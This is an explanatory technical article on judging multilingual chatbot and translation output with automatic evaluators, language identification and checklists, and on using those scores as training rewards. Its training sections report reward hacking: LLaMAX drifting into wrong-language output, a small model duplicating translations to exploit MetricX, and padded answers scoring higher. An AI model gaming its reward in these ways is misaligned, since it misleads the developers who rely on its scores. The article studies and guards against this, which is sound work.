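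The F1 floor is much lower in the other two languages. The lowest F1 of any evaluator was 18% in Bhojpuri and 7% in Serbian, so at most about 10% and 4% of those translations were catastrophic. Claude 4's F1 of 61% in Bhojpuri is therefore a better result than its 77% in Arabic. If its misses and false alarms were equally common, then for every 100 catastrophic translations in Bhojpuri it found 61 and wrongly flagged 39 acceptable ones. That helps in choosing which outputs a person should check first, but Claude 4 used as a filter would still let through many answers in the wrong language.

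Anyone who reports F1 should therefore also report what flagging everything would score.

### Mixed-language and empty outputs

In the WMT25 data, the wrong language often came with other faults. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, isolated the problem in a small challenge set. They took 18 news passages for which they had English, Japanese and Chinese versions and asked evaluators to score translations from Japanese into Chinese. One "translation" was simply the English text. The other was a mixture of English and Chinese, written by one of the researchers so that a reader of both languages would understand all of it. They then counted which version got the higher score:

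| Evaluator | Reference | Mixed text higher | English text higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | No | 1 | 17 |
| UvA-MT, built on Gemma 3 12B | No | 1 | 17 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 2 | 16 |
| Polycand-2 | No | 17 | 1 |
| mr7.2.1, built on Gemma 3 27B | No | 18 | 0 |
| Baselines with a reference, including chrF and COMET-22 | Yes | 18 | 0 |

Three evaluators almost always gave a higher score to a text with no Chinese in it. With 18 passages from one language pair, we can't say how common this is elsewhere, but 17 out of 18 is far too lopsided to be chance. The test may somewhat exaggerate the fault, because people had translated the other two versions from the English, so the English was unusually natural and complete. But English and Chinese are very easy to tell apart, and Knowles and colleagues point out that the problem is harder when the languages are similar.

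They also tested whether evaluators use the label for the target language. They scored 20 pairs of English sentences that differed only in British or American spelling, with the target labelled as English, British English or American English. The label made no difference, and Polycand-2 scored the American version higher in 16 of the 20 pairs even when the label was British. A developer can run the same test by changing only the requested dialect in the prompt. If the scores stay the same, the evaluator does not take the requested dialect into account.

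Some evaluators give a respectable score to an output that contains no text at all. MetricX-25 placed empty translations around the middle of its range. UvA-MT correctly gave them all very low scores, but when Knowles and colleagues paired an empty source with real text instead, it scored some of the longer texts about as high as an average translation. UvA-MT also rated a barely trained translation system, whose output was almost entirely nonsense, about as highly as good WMT systems. One line of code can reject empty outputs, so there is no need to rely on the evaluator to catch them.

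### How language identification works

A developer can also check the language with a separate language identification tool, a small, fast program that reads a text and returns a language label, usually with a probability. Several of the most widely used tools, including GlotLID and OpenLID, are built on fastText, an open-source text classifier. fastText turns every word and short character sequence into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the text and feeds the result into a single layer that gives each language a probability. If the highest probability is below a threshold such as 0.5, the tool can return "undetermined" instead of a language.

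The tool doesn't depend on the answer's meaning, so good content can't skew its result. It can run before the evaluator or as part of the reward in training.

Script is the easiest thing to check. Every character has a Unicode code that shows which script it belongs to, so a program can measure the share of Cyrillic letters in a Serbian answer almost without error and without a language model. This check would have caught the Latin-script Serbian at WMT25. An answer in Cyrillic may still contain a few Latin letters in names and web addresses.

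Telling Hindi from Bhojpuri, or one kind of Arabic from another, is much harder.

### Accuracy on small languages and close dialects

Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested eight language identification tools on 373,230 lines of web text that volunteers had labelled, covering 109 languages and dialects. The scores are F1, calculated for each language and then averaged. GlotLID scored 68.6% on the 96 languages it covers and 60.4% on all 109, since a language it doesn't cover counts as zero. CLD2, an older tool from Google, scored 79.3% on the 68 languages it covers, but it leaves out many smaller ones. GlotLID scored 96.5% on clean, professionally translated sentences.

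The figure for chatbot answers probably falls between these two. Chatbot answers are usually longer and cleaner than lines from web pages, which include menus and lists of names. GlotLID labelled one English line, a list of football clubs, as Banjar, a language of Borneo. Some of GlotLID's recorded errors may be the volunteers' mistakes. They labelled one line Uzbek and GlotLID labelled it Uyghur, but it appears to be Uyghur written in Latin letters.

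For many small languages, however, GlotLID was trained mostly on Bible translations and other religious texts, so it may do worse on an answer about mobile banking, even if it scores well on Bible text. An LLM isn't an obvious replacement. On a sample from several test sets, GPT-5 scored almost as high as GlotLID in 76 widely supported languages (91.8% against 93.5%) but far lower in African languages (66.6% against 90.6%). Bible passages in the test data explain part of GlotLID's lead in the African languages.

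Averages over many languages also hide confusion between close relatives. On a test set with nine varieties of Arabic, the first version of GlotLID (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) recognised about 80% of the Egyptian sentences, but only 32% of the sentences it labelled Egyptian were Egyptian. OpenLID-v3 can't tell eight Arabic dialects apart because its developers merged them into one label. When Serbian was written in Latin script, OpenLID-v3 recognised it for only 31% of social media users and in 54% of sentences from parliamentary debates, often confusing it with Bosnian or Croatian.

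People don't always agree on these labels either. In *CommonLID*, more than half of the cases where two volunteers labelled the same line differently involved two kinds of Arabic. Kargaran and colleagues note that Arabic speakers often switch between formal and everyday language, sometimes within a sentence. The WMT25 annotators agreed much more about Egyptian Arabic, but they judged longer passages and knew which dialect the user had asked for.

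Requiring two tools to agree makes their labels more precise but rejects more good text. On three small languages of northern Italy, Fedorova and colleagues found that precision rose from 97.6% with GlotLID alone to 98.5% when OpenLID-v3 had to agree, while recall fell from 75% to 69%. The rule would have rejected all of the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian social media texts, because the two tools never agreed on them.

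### Setting up the check

A developer has one advantage over people who sort web text: the likely mistakes are known in advance. A chatbot asked for Bhojpuri may answer in Hindi or English, but hardly in Finnish. The developer can therefore compare only the probabilities of the likely languages and ignore the rest. When Kargaran and colleagues limited GlotLID to the languages in a test set, its F1 on 159 languages rose from 0.85 to 0.93. (Part of the gain came from leaving out text in other languages.)

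How far to trust a warning depends on how often the model really uses the wrong language. Suppose a tool flags 80% of answers in Modern Standard Arabic and wrongly flags 20% of those in Egyptian, which is roughly how GlotLID's first version did on single sentences. Out of 1,000 answers:

| Answers in Modern Standard Arabic | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
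|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 488 | 78 | 86% |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 8% |

The check works well when most answers are in the wrong dialect, as at WMT25. Once the developer has fixed most of the problem, most of the answers the check rejects are good Egyptian ones, so it makes more sense to send flagged answers to an Egyptian Arabic speaker than to discard them.

The same arithmetic applies to collecting text. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Caswell and colleagues, in which a tool had a median F1 of 98% on test data, but the web text collected with it had a median precision of only 5% across languages.

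The developer can estimate the false alarm rate by running the tool on 200 texts by native speakers that roughly match real answers in length and topic. If it flags 20 of them, the estimated rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Including texts with borrowed words and names is useful because many speakers mix languages in everyday writing and may want a chatbot to do the same.

To test the evaluator itself, the developer needs the same answer in the requested language and in the one the model tends to use instead. Native speakers can write these pairs for Bhojpuri and Hindi. For Serbian, a program can convert Cyrillic to Latin letters without changing a word, so any difference in score must come from the script. If the prompt asks for Cyrillic and a reward model scores the Cyrillic version higher in only about half of 200 such pairs, its scores don't reflect that part of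 the request.

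## Using the score as a training signal

An evaluator that badly overrates one answer in a thousand can still rank systems well, because one wrong score hardly changes an average. But a model trained on that evaluator's scores can learn to produce mostly overrated answers, because training works like a search for them.

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's Yoruba answers have a fault that the evaluator scores above any good answer. The developer samples eight answers to each prompt, fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest score, and repeats. A faulty answer wins whenever at least one of the eight has the fault, so a share p of faulty answers becomes

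1 − (1 − p)^8

If the fine-tuned model produces the fault as often as the winning answers did, the share of faulty answers rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, 6%, 40% and 98% in four rounds. Real training usually moves more slowly, but the average score still rises in every round, so the fault doesn't show in the training curve. A test set of 300 ordinary answers probably wouldn't have revealed it before training either, since about three out of four such sets would contain no faulty answers.

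### Over-optimisation with early QE models

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained translation models with eight candidates per sentence and a QE model as the reward. In many of their runs the reward kept rising while the translations got worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

The QE model, an earlier relative of COMETKiwi, gave very high scores to some plainly wrong translations. For a Chinese phrase about how to drink Red Label whisky, a correct English translation scored 2.84. A version that added advice to drink responsibly and never alone scored 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58. Such errors were rare early in training but could become much more common later.

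The worst results came from NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, when He and colleagues trained it to translate between English, Ukrainian and Czech. They compared its outputs with reference translations using two trained metrics. On average, COMET-22 rose by 2.4 points and BLEURT fell by 18. Many of the outputs were in the wrong language, so BLEURT was the more accurate metric here. COMET-22 probably rose because it resembles the QE model that supplied the reward. Llama 2 improved on both metrics with the same reward and languages, so success with one model doesn't show that a reward is safe for another.

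He et al. repaired the training by rejecting any candidate that was in the wrong language or was much too long or too short for its source. NLLB-200 then finished about 6.5 BLEURT points above its starting level instead of 18 below it. Professional translators judged Llama 2's translations after the repaired training at least as good as its earlier ones in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. Nobody checked Ukrainian or Czech by hand. He et al. also warn that invented content of a normal length would still pass these checks, and that language identification is unreliable for very small languages.

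### How WALAR changes the reward

A stronger QE model can still give near-perfect scores to output in the wrong language. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used a large version of MetricX-24, whose scores run from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. In one example, a model had to translate an English sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, and an English paraphrase scored −3.08.

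They then trained LLaMAX, an open translation model with 8 billion parameters, on the MetricX score alone. The share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%, and in some languages it learned to repeat the source text. The training included a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but at the strength they used it didn't prevent this. The same problem can occur in high-resource languages. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), about 70% of the outputs of models trained to translate into Chinese were not in Chinese, and rebalancing the rewards reduced this to 5.6%.

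A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, exploited a different fault in MetricX by writing every translation twice. MetricX can take a reference translation as an optional input, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly.

The team's method, WALAR, keeps MetricX but adds two checks:

reward = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

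reward = MetricX score + 20 × F1, otherwise

The language check uses GlotLID and a tool that finds and masks passages in a second language. F1 combines precision and recall to measure how well the words of the source and the translation match. A multilingual model turns each word in its context into a list of numbers, and two words form a pair if their lists are similar enough. (The program counts tokens, which may be smaller than words.) Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, so padding lowers it. Recall divides by the number of words in the source instead, so omissions lower it. If a 10-word source and a 10-word translation have 8 pairs, F1 is 0.8 and adds 16 points to the reward. If the translation has 10 more words that match nothing, F1 drops to 0.53 and adds 10.7 points.

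Word matching would be dangerous without the language check, because a copy of the source would match it perfectly. Masking handles the subtler case, where copying a few words from the source raises a translation's F1.

WALAR trains with GRPO, which compares each output with the others for the same source:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs more likely if they have a positive advantage and less likely if they have a negative one. The team sampled eight outputs per source, but four are enough to show the effect. Three of the MetricX scores below are real and come from the gymnastics sentence. The faithful translation's score and both F1 values are invented.

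| Output | MetricX | Advantage with MetricX alone | F1 | WALAR reward | Advantage with WALAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Chinese | −2.60 | −0.21 | 0.80 | 13.40 | +1.09 |
| Chinese with added content | −2.05 | +1.26 | 0.60 | 9.95 | +0.90 |
| Korean | −2.36 | +0.43 | – | −25 | −1.00 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 | −1.48 | – | −25 | −1.00 |

With MetricX alone, training makes the faithful translation less likely and the Korean one more likely. The scores differ by only about a point, but GRPO's normalisation enlarges the differences. With WALAR, training makes both outputs in the wrong language less likely. It still reinforces the padded translation almost as much as the faithful one, because the two scores of −25 account for most of the spread in the group. Padding matters more once the model has stopped using the wrong language. In a group of two faithful and two padded translations,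 the faithful ones would get an advantage of +1 and the padded ones −1, while MetricX alone would reverse these values.

### What each part of the reward contributed

Liu and colleagues also trained LLaMAX with parts of the reward left out. The spBLEU and xCOMET columns give average scores for translations from seven languages, including English, Hindi and Swahili, into many others. An output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible xCOMET score.

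| Training reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMAX) | 15.7 | 65.7 | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX | 1.5 | 0.0 | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.4 | 70.8 | 4.0% | 79 |
| WALAR | 18.1 | 70.3 | 4.4% | 65 |

The language check alone fixed the collapse, but the translations remained too long compared with the human references, which averaged 62 tokens. spBLEU, which counts word pieces shared with a reference, also stayed below its original level. A developer using only xCOMET would have chosen the version with just the language check over the full method.

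The weight of 20 on the F1 is less well supported. When the team tried other weights on a validation set, a weight of 5 gave about 80% of the gain in spBLEU and the highest xCOMET score. Raising the weight from 5 to 20 increased spBLEU from 18.3 to 19.7 but lowered xCOMET from 74.0 to 72.5. The team chose 20 because they trust spBLEU more in low-resource languages and suspected that training on MetricX had inflated the neural metrics. Both reasons are sensible, but nobody asked native speakers to compare the versions.

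WALAR raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU across 1,414 language directions from 17.3 to 19.5. LLaMAX's average score from an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which also used a reference translation, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Translation into Swahili improved more than average, from 13.2 to 17.2 spBLEU. Qwen3-8B, a general LLM, gained only half a point on average, and its Swahili remained very poor at 3.4. NLLB-200, with 1.3 billion parameters, still had a higher average than any of these models, at 24.3.

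Native speakers compared translations by LLaMAX before and after WALAR in two directions:

| Direction | WALAR better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is the best evidence that the improvement is real, especially for Kannada, though it covers only two language directions. The training data left out target languages that MetricX doesn't support and most target languages written without spaces between words. WALAR improved translation into some languages that weren't in its training data, but it hasn't been shown to work in a language like Maasai, where the QE score may carry almost no information.

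Training on a QE score doesn't always cause a collapse. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained NLLB-200 on the average of a COMETKiwi score and a measure of similarity in meaning. Translations from English improved in all 13 target languages on chrF++, which was not part of the reward. Neither part of the reward checks the language of the output, so the result may be partly because training changed only a small set of added parameters.

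In Yoruba, the larger of Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' two models gained only 0.12 chrF++ points, and its COMET-22 score fell by 0.006. They read the fall as a sign of reward hacking, but such a small change is weak evidence. They did have an earlier warning. Before training, they scored six translations of known relative quality for each of 50 sentences per language. In Yoruba, COMETKiwi's scores followed the quality order less closely than the similarity measure's did, with correlations of 0.81 for COMETKiwi and 0.94 for the similarity measure, ignoring sign. A developer can run this check in an afternoon, and should add some fluent outputs in the wrong language to the six translations.

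### Choosing an evaluator to grade the result

The evaluator that supplied the reward during training is a poor choice for measuring the improvement afterward, because it will again give high scores to any answers that exploit its mistakes, and the developer will mistake those scores for progress.

COMET-22 had this problem at WMT25, where its system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770 once Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems that teams had probably tuned on metrics. Changing the set of systems can by itself change these scores, and the small LLM judge Command R7B lost 0.09, but nearly all the COMET-based evaluators improved. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

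Switching to another metric may not help if the two are closely related. In one experiment in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, a model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and COMET-22 was used to select one. Compared with the model's normal output, the results were:

| Metric | Normal output | Selected with COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| COMETKiwi | 81.2 | 82.0 |
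| xCOMET | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| chrF | 43.2 | 39.8 |

Four metrics gave the translations higher scores, but they were trained on similar human ratings and probably share some mistakes. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that quality fell, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. But human ratings of a similar system confirmed that COMET-22's scores were inflated. LLM judges have the same problem. When Prometheus 2 was used to select Chinese-to-English translations, its own average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.1, while COMET-22 and chrF both fell.

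An evaluator used in training should therefore not grade the result, and neither should one trained on the same ratings or built on the same base model. The same applies to smaller checks within a reward. Liu and colleagues used GlotLID both to penalise the wrong language in training and to measure how often the trained model used the right one. For Swahili, that measure rose from 83% to nearly 100%. Most of the rise is probably real, but some could come from the model learning to write text that GlotLID more readily labels as Swahili.

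For translation, a string-matching formula and a few hundred references make a good independent check. Open-ended answers rarely have references, so native speakers need to compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. Results should be reported separately for each language, because an average can hide a loss. In one run by He and colleagues, average BLEURT rose by 7.7 points and German to English by almost 19, but English to German fell by 1.4.

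### Fluent Norwegian from a disfluent judge

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* that a developer can train a model to be fluent without an evaluator that has perfect command of the language, though the translation results might suggest otherwise. They started with a model trained on a lot of Norwegian text, used 1,000 English examples to teach it the format of a conversation, and then trained it on Norwegian prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge, Mistral Nemo, scored them from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness, safety and suitable length.

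This is on-policy training, in which the model learns only from its own answers. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same starting model on answers machine-translated from English. Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. They preferred the on-policy model to the one trained on translations in 67.5% of comparisons, and to Mistral Nemo itself in 91.8%, with ties counted as half.

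So the model wrote much better Norwegian than its judge, probably because it learned from its own answers rather than from text the judge wrote. The judge's scores only made some of those answers more likely than others, and nearly all of them were already fluent. The other model picked up some unnatural phrasing from the translated answers it was trained on. Repeating the training with eight different judges gave similar results. The judges scored between 39 and 84 on an automatic fluency scale, and the models trained with them all scored between 92 and 94.

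On-policy training kept this model fluent, but Samuel and colleagues point out that it can't teach a model a language. The starting model must already write well, and few models do in Maasai or Emakhuwa. The judges also understood Norwegian, answering 86–92% of the questions on a reading test correctly, even if they wrote it badly. The native speakers rated only fluency, so their preferences don't show whether the judge's factual mistakes affected the answers.

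LLaMAX also learned from its own outputs, and it collapsed, so on-policy training doesn't prevent reward hacking. The outcomes differed because the evaluators made different kinds of mistakes. Mistral Nemo's weak Norwegian apparently didn't make it favour awkward answers, so its mistakes didn't train the model to write them. MetricX gave high scores to text in the wrong language, which LLaMAX could easily produce. Before training, a developer should therefore look for faults that consistently raise the score, since random errors mostly slow training.

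### Repairs for answers without a source text

WALAR's language check can be used for chatbots almost unchanged. Samuel and colleagues did something similar when they told the judge to score English answers to Norwegian questions no higher than 2 out of 10. Their starting model often answered short prompts in English, but after 50 training steps it always answered in Norwegian. If the judge can't reliably tell the target language from similar ones, a separate language-identification tool is safer than an instruction.

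The check also fixes a problem in GRPO. If a reward model scores one language higher than another for the same content, the difference cancels out only when all the answers to a prompt are in the same language. If one of eight answers to a Bhojpuri question is in Hindi, and the reward model scores Hindi higher, that answer gets an advantage unrelated to its quality.

However, false alarms do more harm in training than in a filter. Suppose a tool mistakes a fifth of good Egyptian Arabic answers for Modern Standard Arabic. If each gets the lowest possible reward, the model will learn to avoid whatever words caused the mistake, and may end up writing an exaggerated Egyptian that nobody speaks. For close dialects, a small penalty is better than −25, and native speakers should check the answers the tool rejects. Masking needs similar care where people normally mix languages.

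Word alignment doesn't work for open questions. A good answer to "How do I prepare for a job interview?" shares few words with the question, so rewarding matches would teach the model to repeat the question. The length limits that He and colleagues used also depend on a source text, which gives a translation a natural length that an answer to an open question lacks.

Part of the score can still be used as a training signal when the prompt includes a text, as in summarising or answering questions about a leaflet. A developer could reward only precision, the share of the answer's words that match something in the text. This would discourage invented details without requiring the answer to cover everything in the text. It would also reward copying whole sentences, so the developer would need to give it a small weight and limit copied passages. Precision can't detect a missing "not", because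 the remaining words still match.

For other questions, a trusted answer can take the place of the source. Samuel and colleagues gave their judge a human-written English answer and told it that this might not be the only good answer. They also told it to mark down long answers to simple questions. English answers are much easier to get than Norwegian ones, and the judge can use them to check the content even if its Norwegian is weak. This has not been tested in a language that the judge barely understands. A few hundred wrong answers, each paired with the correct English answer, would be enough to test it.

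A program should also remove repeated text before scoring and reject answers that imitate the judge's format, for example by including a "reference answer" or a score. These checks need no knowledge of the language, and they catch the trick that the small model used on MetricX.

None of the repairs covers a fault nobody has anticipated. Native speakers should read some of the highest-scoring answers at several points during training, because errors can rise sharply late in training. If they read 60 of these answers from one point and find no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults among the highest-scoring answers at that point is probably below 5%. If they find the same odd feature in four or five of the 60, it's time to stop the run and change the reward, even if the training curve looks good.

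## Choosing a remedy when the evaluator fails

Some faults are easy to fix. An offset for each language corrects a constant shift in scores, and a separate language check rejects Hindi answers to Bhojpuri questions. An evaluator that often fails to identify the better of two answers is harder to fix. The remedies range from a new prompt, which costs almost nothing, to human ratings, which cost money every time.

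A developer can try every remedy on the same human-judged pairs but should keep some pairs back for a final test, because the best score may be partly luck. If six remedies all leave the evaluator right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the best of the six would still score about 64% on 200 pairs.

### Translating the answers and changing the prompt

Most evaluators judge English best, so the simplest remedy is to translate the question and its answers into English and judge the translations. This works only if the difference that makes one answer better survives translation. Suppose the evaluator is right on 85% of pairs in English, and translation wipes out the difference in a share d of them, so that the evaluator has to guess. Its accuracy is then

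0.85 × (1 − d) + 0.5 × d

If d is 20%, accuracy is 78%. An evaluator that is right only 60% of the time in the original language would gain from translation even if d were 70%. But a translator can also reverse the difference, for example by dropping a "not" from the better answer. The 0.5 then becomes 0.15, and accuracy falls to 71% when d is 20%. Translation stops helping the 60% evaluator once d passes 36%.

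Translating an answer into English can add mistakes. A weak translator may turn "saa mbili asubuhi" (8 a.m.) into "2 a.m.", and the judge will then reject a correct clinic time. Translation also hides mistakes, because clumsy Swahili often becomes good English, and Hindi and Bhojpuri answers come out much the same. The developer still has to check the language and wording of the original.

Gureja and colleagues found that reward models did better on their benchmark when the translations were better. They translated from English, so this is only indirect evidence about translating into English, but the quality of the translator probably matters as much in that direction. Translating into English can, at best, raise an evaluator's accuracy to roughly what it is in English. In the tests by Laskar and colleagues, GPT-5 was only a point less accurate in Kazakh than in English, so it could gain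 almost nothing. Qwen3-VL-32B could gain up to 8 points.

The judge's instructions can stay in English even when the answers are in another language. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained judges for English, Spanish and Basque and tested them with English rubrics. Judges trained on English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the correct scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on translated rubrics. On a second test set, which was less like the training data, neither approach was clearly better. Anugraha and colleagues also got their best results with English instructions and English reasoning.

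Showing the judge both answers together is another easy change. *MENLO*, a dataset of 6,423 human-judged pairs in 47 language varieties, tests whether answers read like a native speaker's. Untrained LLM judges did significantly better on it when they compared two answers and had a structured rubric, but they still did worse than human annotators.

### Replacing one score with a checklist

A judge giving an overall score has to notice everything at once, whereas a checklist splits the judgment into small questions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extract a checklist from each instruction, have AI judges and small programs check every item, and combine the results into a reward. For a Swahili question about a medicine leaflet, the items might be whether the answer is in Swahili, gives the right dose and warns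 against use in pregnancy. A program can check the language and look for the right number, so only the warning requires a judge that reads Swahili well.

Sha and Zhu (2026), in *Verifying the Subjective*, apply the idea to seven kinds of subjective task in 50 low-resource languages. Their checklists combine general reasoning steps with task-specific criteria, and the judge has to justify its verdicts. The reward also depends on the quality of the reasoning and on consistent use of the language. They report substantial improvements in reasoning and answer quality, particularly where ordinary reward models do much worse. A developer should still test the checklist in their own language, because a judge that can't read the language can't check most of the items.

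Adding items to a checklist doesn't always help. Suppose a judge marks each of five items correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If one answer meets all five items and the other meets three, the better answer gets the higher total 72% of the time and the lower total 9% of the time. If the answers differ on only one item, the better one wins just 54% of the time and loses 18%. If the judge checks only the item that differs, the better answer wins 64% of the time and loses 4%. The judge's mistakes on the other four items only add noise, so a short list of decisive items is better than a long one.

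A parser, which is a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other, can check grammar. Good parsers exist for many languages that have few preference labels. *SAGA* (2026) combines a parser-based score with a measure of how varied the vocabulary is. A model writes several answers, and training uses only pairs whose scores differ by at least a set amount. This improved grammar in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian across four model families, without any human preference labels. But a parser can't check whether an answer is true, so it should supply one item on the list rather than the whole reward.

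### Adding examples to the prompt

A few judged examples in the prompt can show the evaluator what a good answer looks like. For a small language, *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes these examples from larger Indian languages such as Hindi and Bengali. The researchers tested this on two open reward models in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, using English preference datasets that they had translated and checked by hand.

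Each example consists of a good answer and a bad one. A retriever, a small model that searches for useful text, chooses which examples to put before the question. To train it, the team took answers in the target language that were already labeled "good" or "bad". For each answer, the retriever found the 25 most similar good answers and the 25 most similar bad ones, which makes 625 possible pairs. The reward model then scored the answer with each pair in the prompt. The retriever learned to rank first the pair that raised a good answer's score most or lowered a bad answer's score most.

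These are the accuracies of the larger reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, in percent:

| Language | No examples | Most similar examples | Examples from the trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3 | 57.5 | 64.3 |
| Santali | 43.8 | 45.8 | 67.9 |
| Manipuri | 47.9 | 50.9 | 62.8 |
| Odia | 62.5 | 68.3 | 77.7 |

Without examples, the model was close to guessing in three of the four languages. Simply adding similar examples helped a little here, but on another dataset it lowered accuracy in Santali from 61% to 55%. The trained retriever did better in every test.

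It is less clear that the reward model learned to read Santali from the examples. The retriever uses the answer as well as the question to choose examples, so the two answers in a test pair get different ones. Since its training rewarded it for lowering the scores of bad answers, the retriever may have learned to recognise bad answers itself and choose examples that lower their scores. The results for Santali fit this explanation. Santali gained the most, even though it is unrelated to Hindi or Bengali. Training the retriever this way raised accuracy on Santali from 47% to 61% even without examples from larger languages, and adding those examples raised it to 68%.

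A developer with the same labels should therefore also train a simple classifier and compare the two. If the classifier does as well, it is the better choice because it takes less compute to run. The eight pairs of examples make every prompt much longer. The method can't help where nobody has labelled any answers. Even 68% accuracy means nearly a third of the verdicts are wrong, which is too many for filtering single answers.

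### Supplying references

A reference gives the evaluator something to compare against, so it doesn't have to rely only on its training. Lavie and colleagues report results for two teams at WMT25 that entered versions of their evaluators with and without references. On single translations, a reference raised the accuracy of MetricX-25 from 0.524 to 0.539 and that of TASER from 0.499 to 0.549. When ranking translation systems, MetricX-25 rose from 0.681 to 0.727 and TASER from 0.833 to 0.846. These gains are modest, and the references were written by professional translators.

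A bad reference can distort scores, especially with string-matching metrics such as chrF, which reward a translation for repeating the reference's mistakes and penalize it for correcting them. The human translation into Maasai at WMT25 would have been a poor reference, since annotators rated it 9.6 out of 100. An LLM that is also given the source can detect that the reference is wrong, if it is proficient in the language.

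Machine-made references are much cheaper. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built them for 16 language pairs at WMT26. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, QE models scored the results, and a program picked one translation of each document. At first, a language identification tool flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language. Of the 198 translations into Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 into Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian.

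The team fixed this by changing the score used for selection. They converted the MetricX scores of each document's translations to z-scores and, if the tool detected the wrong language, subtracted three times its confidence. A Russian translation 1.2 standard deviations above average, detected with 95% confidence, would score 1.2 − 2.85 = −1.65 and rank below an average Kazakh one. The number of flagged translations fell to zero, but the same tool supplied both the penalty and the count, as in WALAR. It also mistook some correct Indonesian for Malay, so the penalty lowered the scores of good translations.

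Where human references existed, machine-made ones worked just as well for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF with each kind of reference and compared each ranking with the human ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones. This comparison leaves out the ten language pairs without a human reference, which most need a substitute.

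The quality of the references depended on which model wrote them. On a 100-point scale, human annotators rated references from frontier models within two points of the strongest systems, but those from specialised open translation models were 14 to 17 points behind. String matching also seems to have favoured a system that helped write the references. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of them and ranked first by chrF, but eighth in the human ratings. When comparing systems, a developer should therefore leave out any that supplied references, or at least leave out the references they wrote.

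For open questions, the reference can be a trusted answer in English, as in the Norwegian training by Samuel and colleagues. In *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*, Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025) use a model that is strong in a high-resource language as the standard, which avoids collecting human labels in the target language. The evaluator must then match meanings across languages, and the tools for this are weakest in low-resource languages, where they are most needed. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) scores Thai text against a Chinese source with a reranker, a model that judges how relevant one text is to another. For Tibetan it uses a simpler comparison of meaning, because good rerankers rarely exist for such languages. Rewarding relevance also encouraged long-winded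 text, so the method needed a separate training stage to restore good style.

### Training a multilingual evaluator

If prompts and references aren't enough, a developer can train an evaluator or use an existing one. The models by Anugraha and colleagues are a good place to start because they are open and their training data covers 72 languages. The team began with more than 3 million examples and had GPT-OSS-120B write its reasoning and a verdict for each. They kept an example only if the verdict was correct with both English and translated instructions, and with reasoning in both English and the target language. They then removed examples that a smaller model solved every time and trained Qwen3 models on 100,000 of the rest.

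Here are the accuracies before and after this training, in percent, with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B for comparison:

| Model | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.5 → 87.6 | 80.1 → 82.6 | 68.8 → 72.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.5 → 89.2 | 84.3 → 86.1 | 73.2 → 74.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1 | 85.0 | 72.2 |

The small model gained about 3 points and the larger one 1 or 2. Training therefore looks most useful for a developer who needs a cheap evaluator to score millions of answers. Someone who can already run a strong model would gain little from training in the languages these benchmarks cover.

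Native speakers rated the reasoning that the trained 14B model wrote in their language. On a scale from 1 to 3, it averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the original Qwen3. Annotators often preferred the trained model's reasoning even in very low-resource languages that were absent from its training data. This is encouraging, but sensible reasoning can still end in the wrong verdict. For an unseen language, pairwise accuracy on human-judged answers would be better evidence of how well the model judges.

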